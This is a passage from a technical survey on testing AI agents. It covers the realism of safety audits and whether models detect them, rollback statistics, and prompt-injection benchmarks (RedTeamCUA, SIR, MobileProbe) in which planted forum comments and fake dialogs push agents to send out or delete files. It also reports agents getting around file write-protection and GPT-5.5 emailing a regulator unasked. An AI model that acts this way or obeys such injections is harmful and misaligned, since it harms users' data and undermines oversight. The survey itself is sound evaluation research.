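In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Dish on 24 coding seeds, half of them rephrasings of the other half. They also tested critique refinement on a broader set of 149 seeds. In this method, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action before each turn, revises each twice after criticism from a copy of the target, and continues with the version the copy judges most realistic. The table gives realism win rates,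 with the target model as judge.

| Target | Coding seeds: Petri | Coding seeds: with Dish | 149 seeds: Petri | 149 seeds: with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Dish's gains are statistically significant only on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Neither set of figures is comparable with the 32.8%, because the judges, scenarios and real transcripts differ. With either method, most of these models can still pick out the audit more than 90% of the time.

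More realistic audits also changed how the models behaved. With critique refinement, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor presented obvious evidence of wrongdoing. The more realistic audits were subtler and rarely provoked this.

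### Starting an audit from a real session

The auditor has less to invent if it starts from a real conversation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public Claude Code sessions at the end of a turn and let a Petri-style auditor continue from there. An audit can then begin later in a task than 30 invented turns could reach. They ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 sessions, three seeds and three targets (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

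On a subset of 90 audits from ten sessions, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that the auditor built from scratch with the same seeds. A scan of all 900 audits found none in which the target said outright that it was in a test and five in which it seemed unsure. The same scan flagged one of the 100 real sessions.

The tie between 0.42 and 0.43 is weaker evidence than it looks because the judge read the real prefix together with the continuation. The auditor had at most three exchanges after the cut, so much of what the judge read may have been real. The invented part could still be recognizable as fake. In one audit, Kimi K3 remarked that a made-up file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

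The method did find differences between models. In one seed, the target needs to edit a file that turns out to be write-protected. When Lim and Neo added an explicit instruction not to get around such protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around them entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes still did. The prefixes were off-policy, meaning that none of these targets had written the history it was continuing.

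### One failure in ten branches

An auditor that rewinds after every refusal measures whether the target ever fails, which is different from how often it fails. If a target fails with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The result depends heavily on how many branches the auditor makes. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran one set of audits with rollback and a limit of 235 turns. The median audit had nine branches with Opus 4.8 as the target and five with GPT-5.5. If both models failed on 5% of branches, the "any branch" rate would be about 37% for Opus 4.8 and 23% for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 would look safer only because the auditor had made fewer branches.

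In practice, attempts are seldom independent. Some test cases fail under every wording and others succeed on the first attempt, which keeps the success rate below the formula's prediction. At PIMiner's single-attempt rate of 28.6%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, but its actual rate with up to ten attempts was 42.9%. An auditor that learns from its failures can raise the rate above the prediction. If its first attempt works 5% of the time and the success rate rises by one percentage point with each later attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 63%.

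Later branches may not test the same thing as earlier ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges rate how closely each branch followed the seed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.85–0.88 for first branches but only 0.43–0.52 from the fourth branch on. They kept only branches that stayed close to the seed and selected the most concerning one from each audit. For Sonnet 4.6, the score for concerning behaviour was 0.36, compared with 0.23 in ordinary audits without rollback. For Opus 4.8, it was 0.28, compared with 0.13. Some of this increase may come from length, since even the first branches were several times longer than the ordinary audits.

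Choosing the best branch inflates realism scores too. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to select it, but only 17.6% on separate comparisons.

Petri's judge reads the abandoned branches along with the final one, as a single timeline with the branch points marked, and gives the whole audit one score on each dimension. In Meridian Labs' example, the target gets 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped with the trip after the auditor softened the request. A reader who sees only the 6 can't tell whether the auditor rolled back once or eight times. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the scores are rarely useful on their own and more informative for comparing models, but the comparison is also unfair if one model's audits had more branches.

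Kissane and colleagues scored only the final branch, where the auditor has usually tried hardest. In their seeds, they instruct the auditor to vary its wording if the target behaves well and to stop once the target cheats. The failure rate over final branches is therefore close to the share of runs in which the target fails on any branch.

That rate fits an attacker who can retry freely. A chat user who meets a refusal can open a new conversation and ask again, and the model usually has no record of the first attempt. The attacker in the invoice example can't rewind the agent to step 150. If the agent reads the supplier's document once a quarter, the attacker gets four tries a year. With a 5% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one works in a given year is about 19%, and somebody may notice a failed attempt.

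The "any branch" rate is also wrong for estimating how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, where nobody rewinds the conversation. To estimate that, a tester can switch rollback off, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did in their main experiments, and repeat each audit from the start.

### What an outside tester can no longer restore

Petri's auditor can roll back by default, but it can't prefill unless the tester switches that on. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says this is because many frontier models no longer allow prefilling. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows it but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 don't, so Ahlqvist and colleagues used eight seeds that depend on prefilling with Haiku 4.5 and left them out for the other two. Dish doesn't let the auditor prefill at all. The researchers who prepared environments in advance also switched prefilling off, because they found it made audits unrealistic.

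The restriction applies to unfinished replies. Testers can still supply complete earlier turns, as Lim and Neo did when they gave GPT-5.6 Terra a history from Claude Code. But if a model doesn't allow prefilling, a tester can't start the invoice agent partway through a sentence agreeing to send the bank details and see whether it stops.

Testers also can't restore reasoning that they never received. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 always returned readable reasoning and Opus 4.8 returned summaries. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes returned reasoning or a summary and sometimes neither. A transcript saved from any of these models except Sonnet 4.6 may therefore contain every message and tool call but not the reasoning behind them. Pasting in a summary would make the prefix partly off-policy, because the model didn't write that text at that point.

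Some providers may accept the original reasoning back in a form that the tester can't read. That would help with an exact replay, but the tester still couldn't change a step in the reasoning. Switching to an earlier model may also lose some of the reasoning, as with Claude Fable 5.1.

Missing reasoning also affects the scores. Petri's judge checks the target's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, so when a model shows little of its reasoning, a low score is weak evidence that it suspected nothing. Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid these limits, because they can save all of its reasoning and start it from any text.

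## RedTeamCUA: placing a computer-use agent directly at the attack

When the invoice agent never opens the supplier's document, an end-to-end test records a failed attack even though the agent never encountered it. If this happens often, an agent that is bad at its task will look safe.

RedTeamCUA is a framework for testing computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and control a mouse, keyboard and terminal. It can open the page that holds the attack before the agent starts, so that the agent can't miss it. The Ohio State University team that built it ran 50 tasks both this way and from the beginning. Attacks succeeded at least twice as often when the agent started on the page. The team thinks this is largely because agents get lost on the way to it, but the data don't rule out other causes.

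### A desktop joined to private copies of websites

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) connects a virtual Ubuntu desktop to private copies of three web platforms: a Reddit-style forum, the chat service RocketChat and the file-sharing service ownCloud. An attack can therefore start in a forum comment and end with a deleted file on the desktop, without harming anyone. Testers can start each run from the same snapshot of the desktop.

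Liao and colleagues' benchmark, RTC-Bench, has nine ordinary tasks. In one, the user wants to install a software package described in a forum post. In another, the agent asks an IT specialist over chat how to change the default text editor and then changes it. The benchmark pairs each task with 24 attacker goals. Five are to send a file to an outsider, 14 are to delete, alter or lock files, and five are to disrupt the machine, for example by stopping a service or filling the disk. The user's instruction can be general or specific, and the attacker can write in plain language or in code, so each of the 216 pairs has four versions, for a total of 864 cases.

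The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a comment, a chat message or a shared document. The attacker can't see the user's instruction, but the benchmark assumes that the attacker has guessed its topic. All the injections follow one template, which presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task.

After each run, a script checks the machine to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. GPT-4o also reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent at least tried to achieve it. RedTeamCUA runs each case three times and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

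| Agent | Agent tried | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator without checks | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, asked the user to confirm critical actions and paused when it suspected an injection. Liao and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the agent pauses for a suspected injection or asks for confirmation while carrying out the attacker's goal. In the version without checks, the simulated user approves everything, as an inattentive person might.

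### What Decoupled Eval skips

All the figures in the table come from a setting called Decoupled Eval. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the injection, so Liao and colleagues scripted the actions that open it before the agent takes over. The agent then has ten steps. In the other setting, End2End, the agent begins at the normal start of the task and has 50 steps.

The script sets up the environment state and supplies no earlier turns. This avoids one problem with prefilled histories, which can contain actions that the model didn't take. But the agent has no record of how it got to the page. In early trials, some agents left the correct page and navigated back, apparently to check that it was the right one, which used up some of their ten steps. Liao and colleagues therefore reworded the tasks for this setting. An instruction that originally told the agent which part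 of the forum to search might now refer to "this post".

According to Ohio State University's *RedTeamCUA* (2026), the project's web page, the purpose is to separate an agent's security from its limited skill, because an agent that can't find an injection may still obey one when it meets it. As with the invoice agent that opened the document in only 60% of episodes, the end-to-end rate is a product:

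P(attack succeeds) = P(agent reaches the injection) × P(attack succeeds | agent reaches it)

Decoupled Eval sets the first factor to 1 and measures the second. GPT-4o often couldn't find the page, yet it was the easiest of these agents to mislead once there. An end-to-end test would have given it a lower attack success rate because it navigated poorly. A later version that navigated better would lose this accidental protection, even if it responded to hidden instructions as before.

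Testers can extend the same multiplication to attacks with more stages, but even with two it gives the right answer only if the agent responds to the injection the same way whether it found the page itself or a script put it on that page. The 50-task comparison gives some evidence on whether this holds, though it wasn't designed as a clean test.

The ten-step limit also makes the decoupled figures harder to interpret. On the forum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to send a file to the attacker in 53% of the relevant cases and never succeeded. Liao and colleagues attribute such failures to limited capability. This is plausible, since the agent has to open the file, copy its contents and post them, but an agent that ran out of steps partway through would also fail. They set the limit to save money and acknowledge that it often left too few steps for the user's own task after an attack.

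### Fifty tasks run both ways

For the comparison, Liao and colleagues took the 50 cases with the highest attack success across agents in the main experiment. The table compares these cases with the full benchmark.

| Agent | All cases, decoupled | 50 cases, decoupled | 50 cases, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 7.6% | 46% | 10% |
| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.9% | 100% | 50% |

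RedTeamCUA attributes the drop from the third column to the fourth largely to limited capability, such as failed navigation. It also includes a manual classification of the end-to-end runs by outcome. An attack could fail because the agent never found the page, ignored the injection, said that it had detected an attack, tried to obey and couldn't, or suddenly stopped. With Operator, a check could also block the attack.

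Navigation failures explain the drop fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 25 attacks that failed against it, 15 failed because it got lost. It got past navigation in 35 cases, and the attack succeeded in 25 of those (71%). Getting lost can account for at most 15 of the 25 successes lost when the agent had to do the whole task.

Navigation failures explain the drop in attack success much less well for Operator without checks. When the agent had to find the page itself, the attack failed in 29 of 50 cases, and in 16 of those the agent reached the page but ignored the injection. In the decoupled setting, where a script opened the page, the attack had succeeded in 47 of the 50 cases, so at least 13 of the 16 ignored injections had worked there. Even if the other 13 failures were all navigation failures, the attack succeeded in only 21 of the 37 cases where the agent reached the page, or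 57%, compared with 94% in the decoupled setting.

An ignored injection isn't clear evidence of resistance either. The agent may have recognised that the comment wasn't part of its task, or it may have skimmed past the comment while looking for the instructions it needed. A detection is easier to interpret because the agent says it has seen an attack and declines to act on it.

### One run or three

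Some of the gap may come from how the two settings count successes. In the decoupled setting, an attack counts as successful if it works in any of three runs. RedTeamCUA doesn't state how many runs each case got in the end-to-end setting. The project page lists three runs per task in its general set-up, which might cover both settings. But the hand-sorted outcomes add up to one per case (25 successes and 25 failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21 and 29 for Operator without checks), which suggests a single run.

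This could matter a lot, because the agents were inconsistent from run to run. An appendix to the paper reports the share of cases in the full benchmark in which the attack succeeded in at least one, at least two and all three runs. The average of these three rates is the average success rate of a single run, since a case with two successes, for example, counts towards two of them.

| Agent | At least once | At least twice | All three times | Average single run |
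|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.9% | 32.5% | 21.6% | 32.3% |
| Operator without checks | 30.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Operator | 7.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For Operator without checks, the single-run success rate is about 57% of the rate that counts a case as a success if any run succeeds. If the same proportion held for the 50 selected cases, its decoupled rate of 94% would correspond to about 54% for a single run. That would remove most of the apparent gap with the end-to-end rate of 42%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation reduces the decoupled rate from 100% to about 75%, close to its end-to-end rate of 71% in the cases where it got past navigation.

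If the end-to-end figures come from single runs, the results are roughly what one would expect from agents that respond to the injection the same way in both settings but sometimes fail to reach the page. An agent that ignores an injection two times out of three counts as vulnerable in the decoupled test, but will usually ignore the injection in a single end-to-end run. If the end-to-end tests also counted an attack as successful when it worked in any of three runs, Operator without checks was much harder to mislead when it had to navigate to the page itself.

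The calculation is rough. Liao and colleagues chose these cases because attacks on them often succeeded, so they probably succeeded more consistently than in the benchmark as a whole, which would make the drop from counting alone smaller.

### Cases chosen because the attack worked

The selection can also create a gap by itself. Suppose an attack works in 30% of runs on each of many cases. With three runs per case, it will succeed at least once on about 66% of them (1 − 0.7³). A tester who keeps only those cases can report a success rate of 100%. If the tester then runs each of them once more, the rate will be 30%, although the agent, the attack and the setting have not changed.

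RedTeamCUA's selection is less extreme than this because it used results from several agents. But if the decoupled figures for the 50 cases come from the same runs Liao and colleagues used to choose the cases, they partly reflect luck, and new runs would tend to give lower figures in either setting. A tester could avoid the problem by choosing the cases from one set of runs and then rerunning them in both settings, with the same number of attempts.

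The settings also differ in how the tasks are worded. In the decoupled version, the user may point to the post where the injection is placed, which might make the comments under it seem more trustworthy. RedTeamCUA does not measure this effect directly, but the agents were sensitive to the user's wording in general. Attacks on Operator without checks succeeded in 41% of cases when the user gave general instructions, and in 21% when the instructions for the same tasks were more specific.

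The higher step limit should, if anything, have raised the end-to-end rates, because an agent with 50 steps has more time to complete a harmful action than one with ten.

All this makes the comparison weak evidence about the effect of the starting point. It also limits how far the end-to-end rates generalise. Liao and colleagues picked the cases behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% for their high success, so the rate over all 864 cases would probably be a good deal lower.

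### Newer agents find the page

Liao and colleagues later ran more capable models end to end. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases against Claude Opus 4, in 38 of 46 (83%) against Claude Opus 4.5, and in 25 of 50 against Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 never failed to navigate, and in all 25 failed attacks it wrote that it had detected the injection.

The rise to 83% is roughly what we would expect from the argument for Decoupled Eval. As agents get better at finding pages and completing tasks, attacks that used to fail only because the agent wasn't capable enough start to work, and the end-to-end rate climbs towards the decoupled one. Opus 4.6 still reached the injection every time, but it was better at recognising attacks and caught half of them.

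Once an agent always reaches the page, the first factor in the product is 1 without a script. An end-to-end run of Opus 4.6 already measures how well it resists the attack, without reworded tasks or an unexplained starting page. For tasks this short, better navigation therefore removes the original reason for decoupling.

Cost is still a reason to start an agent at the attack. Liao and colleagues capped decoupled runs at a fifth as many steps as full ones, although the actual saving depends on how many steps the agents use. Because Opus 4 was so expensive, they tested it only end to end, choosing the more realistic setting over the cheaper one. On a task as long as the invoice agent's, a later start would save much more, however good the agent is at finding files.

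Decoupling also helps in comparing defences, because every version of the agent is certain to meet the attack. On the same 50 cases, Liao and colleagues added a warning about malicious web content to the agents' instructions. This cut attack success by nearly half, but the rate stayed around 50% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator without checks. If some agents had failed to reach the attack, the tester would have needed more cases to see the same effect.

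### An attacker that learns from failed runs

RedTeamCUA's injections all use the same template, and newer agents are good at rejecting it. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these agents also resist an attacker that adapts. A language model (Grok 4.3) chooses from a list of general persuasion strategies and writes a forum comment suited to the user's task and the attacker's goal. The system posts the comment on RedTeamCUA's private forum and lets the agent run for up to 50 steps. If the attack fails, the same model reads the record of the run, identifies what stopped the attack and adds a new strategy to a library that all later attempts can use. Each case gets up to ten attempts.

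Xiong and colleagues tested three agents on 50 forum cases. They counted an attack only if the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task in the same run.

| Target | RedTeamCUA's template, one attempt | SIR without learning, up to ten attempts | SIR with learning, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

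The first column suggests how much the choice of cases matters. RedTeamCUA's template succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 16% of these cases, which Xiong and colleagues sampled at random, and in 50% of the cases Liao and colleagues selected for high success. The sets also differ in other ways. For example, one contains only forum cases, and forum attacks generally succeeded less often than chat attacks. The stricter rule for success probably has a small effect, because in RedTeamCUA's end-to-end runs with Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent also finished the user's task every time an attack succeeded.

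Comparing the first and last columns exaggerates what SIR adds, because the template got only one attempt. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the template would just reproduce the same text, but the agent's response to that text can still change. In RedTeamCUA's tests with fixed text, attacks on Operator without checks worked in at least one of three runs in 31% of cases, but in all three in only 6%. Ten runs of the template would therefore probably have scored somewhat higher than one.

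The middle column is a fairer baseline because it also allows up to ten attempts. Compared with it, learning from failures raised the success rate by 14 to 20 percentage points. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 24% success rate against Opus 4.8 runs from 14% to 37%. Those cases also cover only two user tasks, combined with various attacker goals.

Xiong and colleagues also tested SIR on a third user task that it had not seen. They stopped the learning, gave SIR one attempt per case and compared its success rate with and without the library it had built up. The library raised the rate from 28% to 48% for Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% for Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. So the gains from learning don't depend on getting ten tries at the same case.

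It is less clear whether SIR's figures include navigating to the injection. Xiong and colleagues describe the runs as end-to-end and use the 50-step limit from RedTeamCUA's full setting. But the instructions they print match the reworded tasks from Decoupled Eval. One says the answer is "in this post", which makes sense only if the post is already open, and the paper doesn't say which page the agent starts on. If the agents started at the post, the 24% and 28% estimate how often an attack succeeds once the agent has reached it. For agents that navigate as well as Opus 4.6 did, that rate should be close to the end-to-end rate.

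An adaptive attacker also makes testing expensive again. Xiong and colleagues estimate that running Opus 4.8 once on all 50 cases costs $250, or $5 per run. SIR succeeded on 12 of the cases after an average of 3.2 runs each. If it used all ten attempts on each of the other 38, it needed about 418 runs, which would cost roughly $2,100.

Starting at the injection would save part of this, but ending the run soon after it could hide successful attacks. SIR's failure analysis found agents that dismissed a comment on first reading but gave in later, after a problem they ran into seemed to confirm the comment. A test that stopped at the first refusal would record those agents as safe.

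## MobileProbe: choosing which step of a recorded run to alter

RedTeamCUA opens a page that the tester picked in advance. That choice is harder on a long task because there are more pages to choose from. The invoice agent reads dozens of emails and documents over its 200 steps, and outsiders could have written many of them. MobileProbe tests agents that operate phone apps. It picks the page separately for each agent, using a recording of that agent doing the task without an attack.

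Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MobileProbe because earlier benchmarks for phone agents fix the attack's position in advance. An agent that never reaches that position is counted as safe, as also happens in RedTeamCUA's end-to-end runs.

### From a recording to a place for the attack

MobileProbe starts by identifying which screens an outsider can write on. Jin and colleagues ran an agent through ordinary tasks in each app and grouped the screens by type, such as an open email or a product page. A person then specified where other people's text can plausibly appear. The resulting templates contain features that identify a type of screen, such as the app's name, and features that identify one instance of it, such as the contact in a message thread.

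The target agent then does the user's task once, with no attack. MobileProbe saves each screen together with the agent's reasoning and action, and looks for screens that match a template. If it finds none, it skips the task. Otherwise it rates each matching step from 1 to 5 on how closely the screen relates to the attacker's goal, how consequential the agent's next action is, and how close the agent's reasoning already is to what the attacker wants. It then places the injection at the step with the highest average rating.

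A language model writes a varied set of candidate injections for that step, and other models discard those that look out of place on the screen. MobileProbe tries the rest in live runs. After each run, a judge model classifies whether the agent ignored the injection, detected and refused it, followed it partly or followed it fully. MobileProbe keeps the three best candidates, has a model write two revisions of each, and continues until an attack succeeds or it has used 15 live runs.

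### Each trial reruns the task

In every MobileProbe trial, the agent has to reach the chosen step on its own instead of resuming from it. An app on the emulated phone monitors the screen, shows the injection when the agent opens the matching page and hides it when the agent leaves. The agent sometimes takes a different route and misses the page.

The recording therefore narrows the search but doesn't shorten the runs. MobileProbe needed an average of 7.9 live runs per case against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tasks in the collection it drew from average 27.8 steps, so that is roughly 220 agent steps per case. Forking from the chosen step would save some of these steps and prevent misses, but all trials would then share one prefix, whereas each rerun produces a fresh on-policy prefix.

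The benchmark has 83 cases in 12 apps. In 44 cases the attack is text in ordinary content such as an email, and in 39 it is a fake dialog box inside an app. The three targets were Gemini 3.1 Pro alone; Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with UI-Ins-7B, a smaller model that locates items on the screen; and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model small enough to run on a device. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack method | Live runs for refinement | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
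|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates from earlier benchmarks | None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| One attempt by a language model | None | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| Genesis, adapted to phones | Up to 15 | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.4% |
| PAIR, adapted to phones | Up to 15 | 56.6% | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| MobileProbe | Up to 15 | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |

Genesis and PAIR are older automated attackers that also learn from feedback, so they are the fairer comparison. Most of MobileProbe's success comes from refinement. Without refinement, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro falls to 28.5%.

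The two kinds of attack have different criteria for success. For most text attacks, a program checks the phone for the harmful result, such as a message sent to the attacker. For a fake dialog, the agent only has to press "Accept". This may partly explain why dialogs succeeded in 89–96% of cases and text attacks in 78–82%.

### How much the choice of step adds

All five methods in the table used the steps MobileProbe chose, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that choice helps. Jin and colleagues tested the choice separately, but they only measured how often the agent failed to encounter the injection.

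| Who chose the step | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with UI-Ins | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security researcher, before the test | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| MobileProbe, from an agent built on a different model | 12.0% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| MobileProbe, from the target's own recording | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The middle row uses the same rating method as the last row, but its miss rates are close to the human expert's. So the improvement comes mainly from using the target's own recording.

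A rough calculation shows how much missing the page could reduce attack success. Against GUI-Owl, MobileProbe's 85.1% success rate and 6.0% miss rate imply that about 91% of attacks succeed once the agent reaches the page. If the expert's pages were equally good places to attack, their 22.9% miss rate would reduce overall success to about 70%. The same calculation gives about 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true loss is probably smaller, because an agent that misses the page in one live run may find it in the next.

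The value of the three ratings is still unknown. Jin and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time, but they didn't compare the highest-rated step with a randomly chosen matching step. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell whether the ratings identify weak points or any page the agent is sure to open would work just as well.

### Changing one step and comparing the outcomes

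Counterfactual replay measures the importance of a step directly. The tester alters that step in a replay, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcome with what happens without the change. Because the agent's choices are partly random, a difference between one altered run and one recorded run is weak evidence of the step's importance.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, handle this with a placebo. Their benchmark tests whether a model can find the mistake that made an agent fail an office task and repair it by replacing a single action. The system repeats the recorded actions up to that point and checks that every tool result comes out identical. It then runs five continuations with the new action and five with the agent's original action. The score is

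effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo continuations go through the same restoring and restarting, so subtracting their success rate removes any effect of that process. On 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo.

For the invoice agent, the placebo would be the supplier's document without the hidden paragraph. It matters little if the attacker wants the bank details, which the agent would hardly ever send to a stranger unprompted. But an agent can fail the user's task without being attacked, so a placebo matters a great deal if the attacker wants to spoil that task. For text attacks of this kind, MobileProbe's program checks whether the task failed, but GUI-Owl fails 73.5% of its tasks with no attack. A language-model judge also checks the result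 and may filter out some of these failures, but a placebo would measure how often they happen.

Restoring a state can also change the run in ways that are easy to overlook. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no model could add randomness. The restored copies had the same checksums as the originals, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

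The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that as well, all 24 agreed. The restored copies had already agreed with one another, so a tester who only compared branches would have missed the problem. Comparing an altered branch with a placebo branch would still have been fair, since both start from the same state, but neither would have matched the recorded run. The final outcome of the task never changed in this experiment, but with a live model, a tool failure at a different moment might well change what the agent does next.

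### The cost of trying every step

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses counterfactual replay to measure the effect of each document that a search agent retrieves. It deletes one of the ten documents in a search result, replays the run from there, and repeats this for each document at every search step. A run with 20 searches requires 200 replays.

Altering each step of the invoice agent's run once, and continuing the run from there each time, means running 200 steps, then 199, and so on down to 1. That adds up to 20,100 steps, or about 100 full runs. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, with caching, this costs about $980, compared with about $8 for one full run. Five altered and five placebo continuations per step would cost nearly $10,000 for a single wording of the attack. The total grows with the square of the task's length, because a task twice as long has twice as many steps to alter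 and, on average, twice as many to rerun after each.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which steps matter without replaying any. Their predictor, BranchPoint-Latent, turns the log of a run into a graph of messages, tool calls and stored memories. It computes 13 features of each event, such as how central the event is in the graph and how much it differs from earlier ones. A set of decision trees then ranks the events. Cha and colleagues trained the trees on the results of replays with one event removed at a time. Once trained, the predictor needs no model calls.

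MobileProbe measured what share of the most influential events, according to replay, appeared in the predictor's top five. On kinds of runs not seen in training, the predictor scored 0.93, while a simpler formula using the same features scored 0.73. But five events picked at random scored 0.45. In the invoice task, five random steps would include any given step only 2.5% of the time, so the search there is much harder.

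In another test, which is closer to a long task, they trained a similar model to find the step that people had blamed for a failed run. The model picked that step in 37% of runs averaging 9 steps and in 24% of runs averaging 52 steps. Random guessing was right in 5% of the longer runs.

An attack tester couldn't use the predictor unchanged. It estimates the effect of removing an event, whereas an injection adds something, and an outsider can write only in certain places. It also assumes that a replay always gives the same result, and most of its training runs came from question-answering and similar datasets adapted for the purpose. A tester could apply the same approach by replaying injections at a sample of steps and training a new predictor on the results. MobileProbe's ratings take less work to produce, but they rely on a model's judgement, with no replay data to check it.

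### The attacker OpenAI built for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find injections that work on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs what OpenAI calls a "counterfactual rollout" to show how the agent would behave if it met the injection. The attacker gets back all of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the draft and tries again, often several times, before settling on an injection.

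This gives the attacker far more to learn from than a pass-or-fail result, as well as an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. That suits OpenAI's purpose of finding attacks before criminals do and training the agent against them. But such an attacker's success rate would probably overestimate what an outsider could achieve with the same number of attempts.

OpenAI publishes no success rates or costs. It also doesn't say whether a simulated run begins at the injection or at the start of the task, or whether the agent's tools are real. This matters because OpenAI reports attacks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and a short simulation would miss how they end.

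### Recorded results after the change

Once a changed step alters what the agent does, the rest of the recording no longer matches the run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) measured how quickly this happens to web agents. It removed the action an agent had chosen at the first step from the agent's options, then ran the agent again. Over the next three steps, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 22–28% of pairs. After one step, the two runs' pages shared only about half of their combined vocabulary. If the agent's choices are partly random, some of this divergence would have happened without the change, but the recorded pages would be just as useless.

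Suppose the invoice agent reads the altered document and emails the supplier to ask whether the instruction is genuine. The recording contains no reply to that email. If the scaffold returns the next recorded result anyway, perhaps a confirmation that a spreadsheet was saved, the agent receives the result of an action it didn't take.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a safer procedure. Before the changed step, the system returns a recorded result only if the agent's call strictly matches the recorded one, and a mismatch stops the replay. From the change onward, both the model and the tools run live. The tester therefore needs a working environment in the right state, or a model that generates the missing results, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

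Using recorded results for as long as the agent's calls still match, and discarding the runs that diverge, would bias the result because the discarded runs would include most of the successful attacks. An agent that obeys the hidden paragraph will make calls that the recording doesn't contain, while one that ignores it is likely to carry on much as before.

### Attacks that need more than one step

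MobileProbe places a single injection in each run, and a one-step replay also changes only one thing, but some attacks work only in combination. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 576 cases on each of four models, with up to three attempts per case. A direct instruction in one place never succeeded, while the paper's attacks spread over several steps succeeded in 17–32% of cases.

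The success rate was zero partly because the baseline was crude: its single instruction stated the attacker's goal openly. MobileProbe's refined single injections did far better against other agents. Spreading an attack over several steps doesn't guarantee success either, since fixed multi-step attacks written by hand succeeded in only 2–6% of the same cases. But if each part of an attack is harmless by itself, a tester who alters one step at a time will find no effect and may conclude that the agent is safe.

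Trying every pair of steps is impractical on a long task. The invoice run has 19,900 pairs, and one continuation for each would take about 2.7 million agent steps. A single recording also doesn't reliably show where the second part should go, because the agent's response to the first part may take it to pages that the recording doesn't include. The tester therefore has to run the agent with the first part in place before choosing a position for the second.

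## The milestone method: estimating a long attack from its stages

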